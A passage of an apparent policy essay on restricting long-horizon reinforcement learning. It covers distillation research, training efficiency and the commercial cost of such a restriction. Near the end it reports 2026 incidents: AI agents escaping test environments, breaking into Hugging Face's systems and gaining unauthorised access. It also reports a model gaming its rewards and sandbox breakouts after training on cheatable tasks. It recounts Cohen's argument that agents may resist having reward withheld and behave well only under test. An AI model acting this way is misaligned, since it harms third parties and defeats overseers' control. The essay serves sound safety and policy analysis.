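| Meyerson and colleagues | Nothing, as there is no training | A complete strategy and a full description of each state |

For fixing bugs, this knowledge is easy to find. Programmers have long worked by locating a fault, reproducing it and then correcting it, and GitHub has millions of examples. A restricted developer could probably build similar workflows for bookkeeping or routine legal work. Building one would be much harder for a research project in which nobody knows in advance what work the third week will require.

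Human judgement also takes a lot of time. DeepSeek used 512 attempts for each update of R1-Zero. If each attempt were a 500-step agentic task and a person took one minute to judge each step, a single update would need more than 4,000 hours of work. Filtering out uninformative steps, as PivotRL does, would greatly reduce the number of steps to judge, but a developer would still have to leave most of the judging to another model. Training would then reinforce the steps that the judging model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

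PivotRL's records came from models such as Kimi K2, which had already been trained with agentic RL, so some of the missing knowledge may come from the kind of training that PivotRL replaces.

Models can increasingly plan for themselves how to divide a task. But people often can't tell whether a division was good until the parts are combined, so a model that learns to divide tasks may still need a reward for the final result, as Kimi K2.5's orchestrator did.

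## Copying the results of long-horizon training through distillation

If some skills come only from training with a reward for the whole task, a restricted developer could copy them from a model that someone else trained this way. PivotRL and Kimi-Dev already did this in part, since both trained on records of stronger models' attempts. Full distillation tries to reproduce how the stronger model works through a whole task.

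### Two ways to learn from a teacher

In the simpler method, the teacher attempts a set of tasks and the developer trains the student on the records with SFT. This needs only the teacher's text, but the records contain only situations that the teacher's own actions led to. A student that runs a bad command halfway through a task may end up in a situation that is not in the records.

On-policy distillation has the student attempt the task itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, give the usual form. At each token, the trainer gives both models the student's history so far and compares their probabilities for the next token. It then adjusts the student to reduce this sum, added up over the whole attempt:

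loss at one token = Σ p(student) × ln[p(student) ÷ p(teacher)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the student has just run a command that failed. It assigns a probability of 80% to running the command again and 20% to reading the error message, while the teacher assigns 10% and 90%. Treating each choice as a single token, the loss is 0.8 × ln(8) + 0.2 × ln(0.22), or about 1.36. If training moves the student to 50% each, the loss falls to about 0.51. The teacher never made this mistake, but its probabilities can still be used to train the student on what to do next. The student also gets feedback at every token, not only at the end.

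This method is hard to classify under the two restrictions. The episode can be as long as the task, but each update takes the history as given and changes only the next-token probabilities, so the optimisation horizon is one token. The moderate restriction would allow the method because nobody rewards the finished task. A clause against training on text written by an unrestricted model would not cover it either, because the student writes all the text. The clause would also have to cover the teacher's probabilities. The developer usually needs the teacher's parameters to get those probabilities, which limits the choice of teacher to open models.

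On-policy distillation can go wrong when the student is too weak to act on the teacher's corrections. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, describe how such a student can pick up surface habits from the teacher, such as writing "wait" and changing course, without being able to carry the new line of reasoning through. Its next attempts are then more confused, and the teacher has to correct text from which even a good model might not recover. Their remedy is to run SFT on the teacher's answers first. Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models given enough SFT and then on-policy distillation solved substantially more AIME problems within up to 32 tries than models given SFT alone. The SFT stage could prepare a student for distillation even when it barely raised the student's accuracy.

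### What SFT alone has achieved

In the best-known early result, from 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on R1's outputs and found that they did better than a small model it had trained directly with RL. That work distilled reasoning within a single answer, while more recent work has distilled long agentic attempts.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,535 command-line tasks from real professional work. To prevent shortcuts, they had an independent agent attempt each task and looked for places where the environment already supplied the hard part. For example, if a task required a function that the supplied files already contained, they rebuilt the task so that the agent had to write and debug the function. They then extended tasks with new requirements that depended on the earlier work.

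DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted every task twice, taking 53 turns on average. Zou and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 of these attempts with supervised fine-tuning, which improved its scores on all 12 benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 46.8% to 60.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. The increase from 86.7% to 93.3% on AIME 2025 is a gain of only two problems in 30.

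The student apparently didn't need flawless examples. In a sample of 100 tasks, the teacher passed the tests only half the time, yet Zou and colleagues kept 93% of its attempts for training. Unless the sample was unusual, over 40% of the training examples were failed attempts. The student may have learned mainly from how the teacher worked.

Four case studies, in which each agent had up to 12 hours to improve a program, support the same conclusion. The original model stopped early in three of them, after 12, 67 and 77 minutes. The student used the full 12 hours and got the better final score in all four. In one, the task was to combine several 3D scans of a scene. The original model scored well on a measure it had invented and stopped. The student noticed that its own measurements could miss surfaces visible from only some angles, and changed its method. In the fourth case, the original model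 worked for over 11 hours but submitted a much worse version than its best one. With one run per case, this evidence is only suggestive, but the student's behavior looks very much like the persistence that some people expect only long-horizon RL to teach.

However, "SFT alone" describes only the last stage of this student's training. Qwen3.5-27B already scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, so it had presumably been trained with long-reasoning RL, and perhaps agentic RL too. DeepSeek also used agentic RL to train the teacher.

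### Why another study gives RL most of the credit

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *T1*. They started from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger model from the same family, which solved 43.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. SFT raised this to 49.4%, and RL on whole tasks raised it to 64.0%, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from RL.

The RL stage rewarded each attempt by the number of the task's checks it passed, divided by 20, so the model could get partial reward on tasks it couldn't finish. An earlier RL run skipped SFT and rewarded only complete success. It reached 47.2%, less than SFT alone, although it also used different tasks.

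But Zou and colleagues trained the same 122-billion-parameter model on their attempts, and SFT alone raised its score by 15.0 points. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | SFT before T1 | RL in T1 | SFT by Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 37,484 | 15,000 | 1,535 |
| Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5.6 points | 14.6 points | 15.0 points |
| Time limit per test task | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours |
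| Context window in the test | 96,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 262,144 tokens |

The length of the examples may explain much of the difference between the two SFT results. T1's tasks come from the RST collection. When Zou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of RST tasks, it averaged only 11 turns, about a fifth as many as on Zou and colleagues' own tasks. The quality of the examples could matter as much as their length, and neither study varied the two separately. Yang and colleagues took their SFT model from earlier work and did not try to optimize the SFT stage.

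The test conditions also differ too much for the scores to be comparable. T1 had less time and a shorter context window, and the researchers turned off its explicit reasoning. On the other hand, they evaluated checkpoints every ten steps on the same 89 tasks, and 64.0% was the highest score. Between steps 20 and 60, the model scored 55 to 57%, only 6 to 8 points above the SFT model.

T1's RL still improved on the results of its SFT. The score rose from 28.3% to 38.0% on a separate set of 100 harder tasks, and from 23.6 to 27.9 on a long-horizon benchmark that gives partial credit. The agent also became much more persistent, taking 94 turns per test task, up from 32 before RL. This helped most on medium-difficulty tasks, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest group, it rose only from 30% to 33%.

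The obvious next experiment is to run T1's RL on Zou and colleagues' model. If it added another 15 points, the model would have learned different things from RL than from imitation. A gain of only two or three points would mean that good demonstrations had already provided most of the gain available from RL at this scale.

### How much of the teacher a copy needs

A copy can be surprisingly small. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, used pairs of public models, one from before RL and one from after it. They left the earlier model's parameters unchanged and gave it a soft prompt, which is a series of vectors placed in the input where words would normally go. Training can set these vectors to any values, so they don't have to correspond to words. The researchers collected correct answers from the RL-trained model and adjusted 256 vectors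 to make those answers more probable. They measured success like this:

recovery = (score with prompt − score before RL) ÷ (score after RL − score before RL)

The soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the gain from RL in 22 of 23 combinations of model and subject. Six of these involved agentic tasks. In one, RL had raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.9% to 44.1%, and the original model with a soft prompt scored 45.7%. The prompt contains about 1.3 million numbers, at roughly 5,000 per vector, while the model has 32 billion parameters.

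These results suggest that RL at this scale mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has, which fits the findings of Yue and colleagues on repeated sampling. Zhang and colleagues examined the effects of one prompt they had trained on a mathematics model. The prompt made words like "But" and "Check" more probable and "So" and "Thus" less probable, so the model questioned its intermediate results more often. It closed 87% of the gap between the two models' token probabilities, while written instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2%.

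Some of the recovery figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers picked some prompts by their scores on the test benchmarks, and several of the RL gains were tiny. In one case, RL raised the score only from 11.4% to 12.8%, so a one-point difference in the prompted model's score changes the recovery by more than 70 percentage points. In another, the model with the prompt also received the teacher's guesses about where each bug was. None of the models had more than 35 billion parameters, and RL on million-token tasks might add much more than 256 vectors can hold.

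The trained prompt is only 256 vectors, but Zhang and colleagues needed the RL-trained model's answers to train it, so its small size doesn't show that a developer could have found it without RL. A more useful test for a restricted developer would be to train the same vectors on the original model's own correct answers. If that recovered most of the gain, the RL-trained model would be unnecessary, although a restriction might have to forbid this method too, along with other training on filtered answers.

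### Where a copy falls short of its teacher

Distillation copies a teacher's gains best on tasks like those used for the distillation. Wang and colleagues trained a very small model from scratch on arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then made it a teacher by training it with RL on problems that needed 11 to 14. A student trained by on-policy distillation from this teacher improved 93 to 96% as much as the teacher on problems of 11 to 14 operations, but only 76 to 86% as much on problems of 15 to 17, which neither had trained on.

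They found a worse problem in larger models. They used RL to train three teachers from Qwen3-8B on different sets of mathematics problems, and distilled each into a fresh copy of the same model. The students almost matched their teachers on the easier benchmarks, but on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points below the original model. The teachers had lost even more, 11.4 points, so the students might have copied this weakness. But students of Qwen3-32B, a stronger teacher that was good at the hard problems, still scored 3.0 points below their starting point on them.

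The cause seems to have been the narrow range of training problems. When a tenth of the problems came from a broader collection, the student of Qwen3-32B improved on all five benchmarks and matched its teacher's chance of solving an AIME problem within eight attempts. The tasks in Zou and colleagues' study cover 25 professional fields, and this breadth may be one reason their student lost nothing on mathematics.

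Students also had trouble combining skills they had learned separately. In one experiment, the student learned programming from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another, and improved at both. But on questions about large bodies of code, which need both skills, its score stayed at 44%, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. This is a concern for long tasks, which often need several skills at once. It is also a reason to copy complete long attempts, as Zou and colleagues did, instead of teaching each skill separately.

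### Whether one teacher is enough

All the agentic student models described here learned from teachers that had been through RL. A single developer could therefore give up long-horizon RL and stay fairly close to competitors who still use it, but if every developer gave it up, there would be no new teachers. Distillation's success shows that a developer can follow the frontier without long-horizon RL, but it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the frontier without it.

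One reply is that the necessary teacher models already exist. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released the parameters of strong agents, and nobody can take them back. If long-horizon RL mainly teaches general habits, such as checking results and not giving up, then a developer could copy those habits once and pass them on to each new model. All further progress could then come from better pretraining and permitted kinds of RL.

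Some of the evidence supports this. In 15 of Zhang and colleagues' 23 cases, the original model with a soft prompt matched or beat its teacher, so a teacher's score isn't a strict upper limit. When they joined four prompts from experts in different subjects, the combined average was 67.8%, slightly above the experts' 66.6% average on their own subjects. Zou and colleagues' examples also helped their larger students about as much as the smallest one.

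But Zou and colleagues' students were all smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the reply holds only if an old teacher can keep helping students that are better than it in most ways. None of these studies tests that. A teacher also can't demonstrate how to complete tasks that it can't complete itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed half the sampled tasks, and students can learn good habits from a failed attempt but not how to finish the task. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. Some of that growth comes from better base models, which a restricted developer could also build, but a teacher trained on tasks that take hours may be of little help to a student learning to do tasks that take weeks.

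Hong and colleagues also found that a good teacher can be a poor match for a particular student. They started with small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and gave them two kinds of teacher. One was a version of the student after further RL. The other was a larger model distilled from R1 that scored about as well or better on benchmarks. The students improved substantially with the first kind of teacher but hardly at all with the second.

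To explain this, they split the size of each update into three factors:

(size of average update)² = P × A × C

P measures how much the teacher and student disagree, A measures how strongly the student's parameters respond to the teacher's corrections, and C measures how much the changes from different parts of the text agree instead of cancelling out. A teacher can disagree with the student everywhere and still teach it little if A or C is low. The RL-trained teachers' strongest corrections tended to come at points that determined how the student would proceed, such as the start of a sentence, while the larger teachers' strongest corrections more often concerned technical details such as digits.

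The best teacher for a new model may therefore be an RL-trained version of that same model, which a restricted developer can't make. SFT partly avoids this problem, since students from another company's model family gained a lot from training on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attempts.

A fair test of the reply would start with a base model newer and stronger than any existing open agent. One copy would learn from the existing agents through SFT and then on-policy distillation, while another would get its own long-horizon RL. The test would then compare the two copies on tasks that the existing agents can't do. At present, one good teacher seems enough to bring a follower close to that teacher's level, but there is little reason to expect it to keep the follower at the frontier as the frontier advances.

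### What else the student may inherit

People want to restrict long-horizon RL partly because of the goals it might give a model, so it matters whether a student picks up more than its teacher's skill. Some working habits do carry over. One soft prompt made a model check its results as its teacher did, and Zou and colleagues' student kept going when the original model would have stopped. Neither result shows that a student acquires its teacher's goals.

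The most direct safety measurement in these studies comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave a model their four prompts together and tested it on XSTest, a benchmark of how models refuse requests. Its score improved from 80.4% to 88.2%. The researchers warn that the test covers only refusals, and that leaving a model's parameters unchanged doesn't guarantee that it stays safe with a prompt attached. The four teachers had trained on mathematics, code, science and following instructions, so the result provides little evidence about teachers trained on long agentic tasks.

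A more informative experiment would use a teacher known to cheat on its tests or exceed its instructions. Researchers would train a student only on attempts in which the teacher did neither, then give the student tasks where cheating would raise its score.

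## What a horizon restriction would cost a developer, and who would accept it

A developer that gives up long-horizon RL loses whatever capability the training adds but saves the compute it would have used. That saving could be large, because a long episode gives a model very little information per token it generates.

### One bit per million tokens

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares how many bits of information a model can receive per token in different kinds of training. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

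In pretraining, the model predicts each token and is then given the correct one. Each token can provide at most about 16 bits, which is enough to pick one token out of about 100,000. Once the model has learned how common each token is, about 11 bits are left, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on 10¹³ tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token.

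In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

This is at most 1 bit, reached when the model succeeds half the time. Ord estimates the length of an attempt from METR's tests of o3, which succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. METR allowed about 16 million tokens per task, including input, and Ord guesses that a million of them were output.

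| Training | Tokens per result | Most information from a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | About 3 billion bits |
| RL on long single answers | 10,000 | 100,000 bits |
| RL on long agentic tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000 bits |

By this count, a developer that trains on 10,000-token answers gets 100 times as much information from its rewards as one that trains on million-token tasks. The real advantage may be smaller because, as Ord notes, a model learns less from tasks it already does well. At a 99% success rate, an attempt provides only 0.08 bits, which would cut the advantage from 100 times to about eight. Longer tasks provide information even less often. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that training on month-long projects would give one bit of learning a month.

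### Why the bits may mislead

Ord stresses that these are upper limits and that a model may learn much less. Developers can also raise the limit. A task with 20 separate checks has 21 possible scores, which can carry up to 4.4 bits, but that gain is small compared with a ratio of a million. Scoring each step would help much more, and *The Horizon Gap* describes a shift toward this as tasks get longer.

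Some bits are also far more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what pretraining teaches is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The soft-prompt experiments support this reply, since 256 vectors were usually enough to recover most of the gain from RL.

Counting bits is also a poor way to predict how much compute training needs. PivotRL gets one result per turn instead of one per attempt, and attempts at software tasks often take dozens of turns. It reached the same score as whole-task RL with a quarter of the turns, but if only the number of bits mattered, it should have needed far fewer.

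Developers have kept scaling up RL. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing what it called its largest planned frontier RL run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, but doesn't say how much of that run was RL.

Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches models narrow skills in great depth. He expects it to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared with each larger pretrained model. The gains in software skill after training on office tasks are some evidence against this, although they may have come from copying a stronger model. If Ord is right, a restricted developer would fall behind mainly in the areas its rivals chose to train on, but rivals choose areas that customers will pay for.

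### Turning lost points into months

The capability loss is easier to picture as a delay. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best model's score has been rising by about 15 points a year. The delay is then

months behind = 12 × points lost ÷ points gained per year

If a restriction lowered a developer's score by 5 points, the developer would be about four months behind. A 2-point loss would put it about seven weeks behind, and a 15-point loss a full year. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the loss.

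The calculation also assumes that the restricted developer improves as fast as everyone else. If it gained only 12 points a year, it would fall another 3 points behind each year, which adds about two and a half months to the delay.

One index may understate the loss on long tasks, because good scores on short questions can make up for poor scores on long jobs. Measuring the delay by task length can give a very different answer. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as The Information reportedly found, then

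months behind = 3.6 × log₂(rival's task length ÷ developer's task length)

A developer whose agents could handle tasks only a tenth as long as its rivals' would be about a year behind in task length, but might be only four months behind on the index.

Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because a customer who wants agents might still lack good ones after the developer's overall score catches up. In four months, the developer might match its rivals' old score on the index, but with better mathematics and worse agents.

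### Which customers would notice

Many customers want an answer, a first draft, or a code change that a colleague will review. They see the result within minutes and can correct it, so they have little need for a model that can keep a long task on course. A developer under the moderate restriction could probably compete for these customers, since it can still train its models to reason at length. Under the strict restriction, it would probably lose the ones with hard mathematical or scientific problems.

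The restricted developer has more trouble when customers want a day's work done unattended. Suppose a model that can't repair its mistakes needs a person's help five times per task, and one that repairs most of them needs help once every two tasks. If each interruption takes 15 minutes of an engineer who costs $100 an hour, the first model costs its user $125 per task and the second $12.50. The restricted developer could make up the difference by charging about $110 less per task, but a discount won't help if the task runs overnight, when no engineer is available.

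OpenAI's own use of agents is some evidence of demand for this kind of work. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. But OpenAI sells agents and employs many of the people best able to use them, so demand at other companies may be weaker.

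Spending on agents also appears to be very uneven. Fortune describes spending of more than $7,000 a day. Most people use agents sparingly, and it reports a gap of more than tenfold between typical researchers and the heaviest users. If 5% of customers spent ten times as much as the rest, they would provide about a third of revenue. A developer under a horizon restriction might therefore keep nearly all its customers and still lose much of its income. A company's total revenue doesn't show how large this risk is, because one subscription can pay for both quick answers and day-long jobs.

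Unrestricted developers can't yet promise uninterrupted work either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safety monitors may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review an action before the agent continues, and a task running through the API stops. As long as such interruptions are common, a restricted developer is at less of a disadvantage.

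A much tighter restriction would rule out far more of the market. On the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, described an agent that works with a person in a sealed room. The agent's episode ends before the door opens, so it has no incentive to affect the world outside. Cohen thinks people could build such an agent, but says it couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. For example, it could advise a trading firm but not make the firm's trades.

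### What the 2026 pauses cost

In 2026 two leading developers stopped some of their RL training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
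|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run restarted under new security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by 31 August |

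OpenAI's summer pause was partial from the start. It first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI wrote elsewhere that the pause in RL "did not halt all research". On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

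The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access when it restarted training.

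*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic built a system during the summer pause to detect models that try to escape their training environments. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still off, pending manual review or an improved detector. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had discarded three days of one model's training after the model began gaming its rewards. It had also frozen all changes to its RL environments for about a month, without stopping training.

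OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said in August that things were "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, even halting progress completely for two weeks would set a developer back only about 0.6 points, much less than the 5 points in the illustration above.

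The pauses therefore show that developers can tolerate weeks of delay, but not that they can reach the same capability without the training, because the models kept what they had learned from earlier RL and both companies later resumed it. A permanent restriction would also affect every later model.

Anthropic may have some of the data needed to measure the loss. It resumed most of its RL but left some high-risk environments off, so it could compare models trained with and without those environments. The comparison would capture only part of the effect of a horizon restriction, because an environment can be high-risk without requiring long episodes.

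The incidents have also made agentic RL more expensive. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all RL training that involves tools, and it estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. A developer that didn't train agents on whole tasks would avoid some of this overhead, but would still need to monitor its agents in use.

Neither company has concluded that its episodes are too long. Fortune (2026) reports that both blamed their RL environments in part, and that Redwood Research thought OpenAI's agents were seeking a high score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Anthropic tested this kind of explanation by training a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several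 of Anthropic's released models.

A developer that accepts this diagnosis has reason to repair its environments before it shortens its episodes. A model can learn to cheat from faulty rewards in short episodes too, so a horizon restriction wouldn't remove the problem. But Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour, and repairing rewards may do little about the long-range goals that worry Carlsmith.

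### Acting alone or together

A developer that restricts itself bears the loss alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It still paused some training that summer. Developers seem more willing to accept a short delay after a serious incident than to commit in advance to a lasting disadvantage.

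A horizon restriction is easiest to accept for a developer that never expected to lead on long tasks. Such a developer may sell mainly to people who review every result, and it can narrow the gap on long tasks by distilling other companies' agents. A developer whose business depends on having the best autonomous agent has much more to lose.

If several developers agreed to the restriction and each lost 5 points, they would all be four months behind where they would have been, but none would fall behind another signatory. They could still fall behind developers outside the agreement. If the best outsider was eight months behind, the signatories could accept the loss and keep a four-month lead, at least at first. If it was two months behind, the outsider would take the lead.

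Anthropic has called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Verification would be especially hard for a restriction on horizons, because a finished model doesn't show how long its training episodes were. Keep the Future Human describes one possible method, attested training, which would give cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to make a model. Inspectors could then check how the code assigned rewards. To enforce a ban on distillation, they would also have to find out who or what wrote the data.

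Even an honest developer might break the rule by accident. Anthropic works hard to avoid training on its models' chains of thought, but found that configuration errors had caused some runs to do so. By the spring of 2026 it was making RL environments faster than it could check them, and during the April freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for various faults. Under the moderate restriction, one wrong setting could spread the reward for a finished task across all its steps, and the developer might not notice for weeks.

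### A law against long-term planning agents

A law could impose a horizon restriction on developers that would never accept one voluntarily. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, proposes such a law. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues that an agent trained to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to stop people from ever withholding that reward, and that an agent far better than people at planning over long periods may find a way to do so.

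They also doubt that tests would reveal the danger. An agent given a real chance to escape might take it. A fake chance works only if the agent believes it is real, and an agent that recognises the test has reason to behave well until it is deployed. They would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

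Cohen and his coauthors define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that RL agents with long horizons are the central example in current research. He accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even wonderful, but says nobody knows how to identify or build them.

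Regulators would need something easier to measure than the definition. Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating how much compute, and what kind of training, an agent would need to acquire them. Models below that threshold would be exempt. He expects the rule to cover some harmless systems at first, and would relax it as the science improves. For other countries, he suggests either restricting access to the necessary hardware or signing treaties with ways to check compliance.

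This proposal differs from both restrictions on training horizons. It has a capability threshold, so a small model could still train on long tasks. The moderate restriction allows a developer to train a very capable model that plans a year ahead if every step is rewarded separately, but this proposal might forbid that model. Short episodes also don't settle what a developer wants a model to care about. Carlsmith points out that a developer wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, although the developer may teach this through short conversations.

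Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he doesn't expect them to act in radically superhuman ways. That reasoning wouldn't cover a model distilled from an RL-trained agent, which imitates the agent instead of a person. At the time of the interview, Cohen thought language models were only weak reinforcement learners and got their strength from imitating human text. Developers have since come to use RL much more in training them, so his exemption would probably cover fewer of today's leading models.

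Later proposals have moved away from regulating how developers train a model. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling a system's agency directly, and treats agency as separate from intelligence. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

Rules based only on an agent's actions would give developers little reason to restrict their training. A regulator would treat a model trained on short episodes like any other agent that works for a day, so the developer would take on the disadvantages of restricted training and still face the same limits on use as its rivals.
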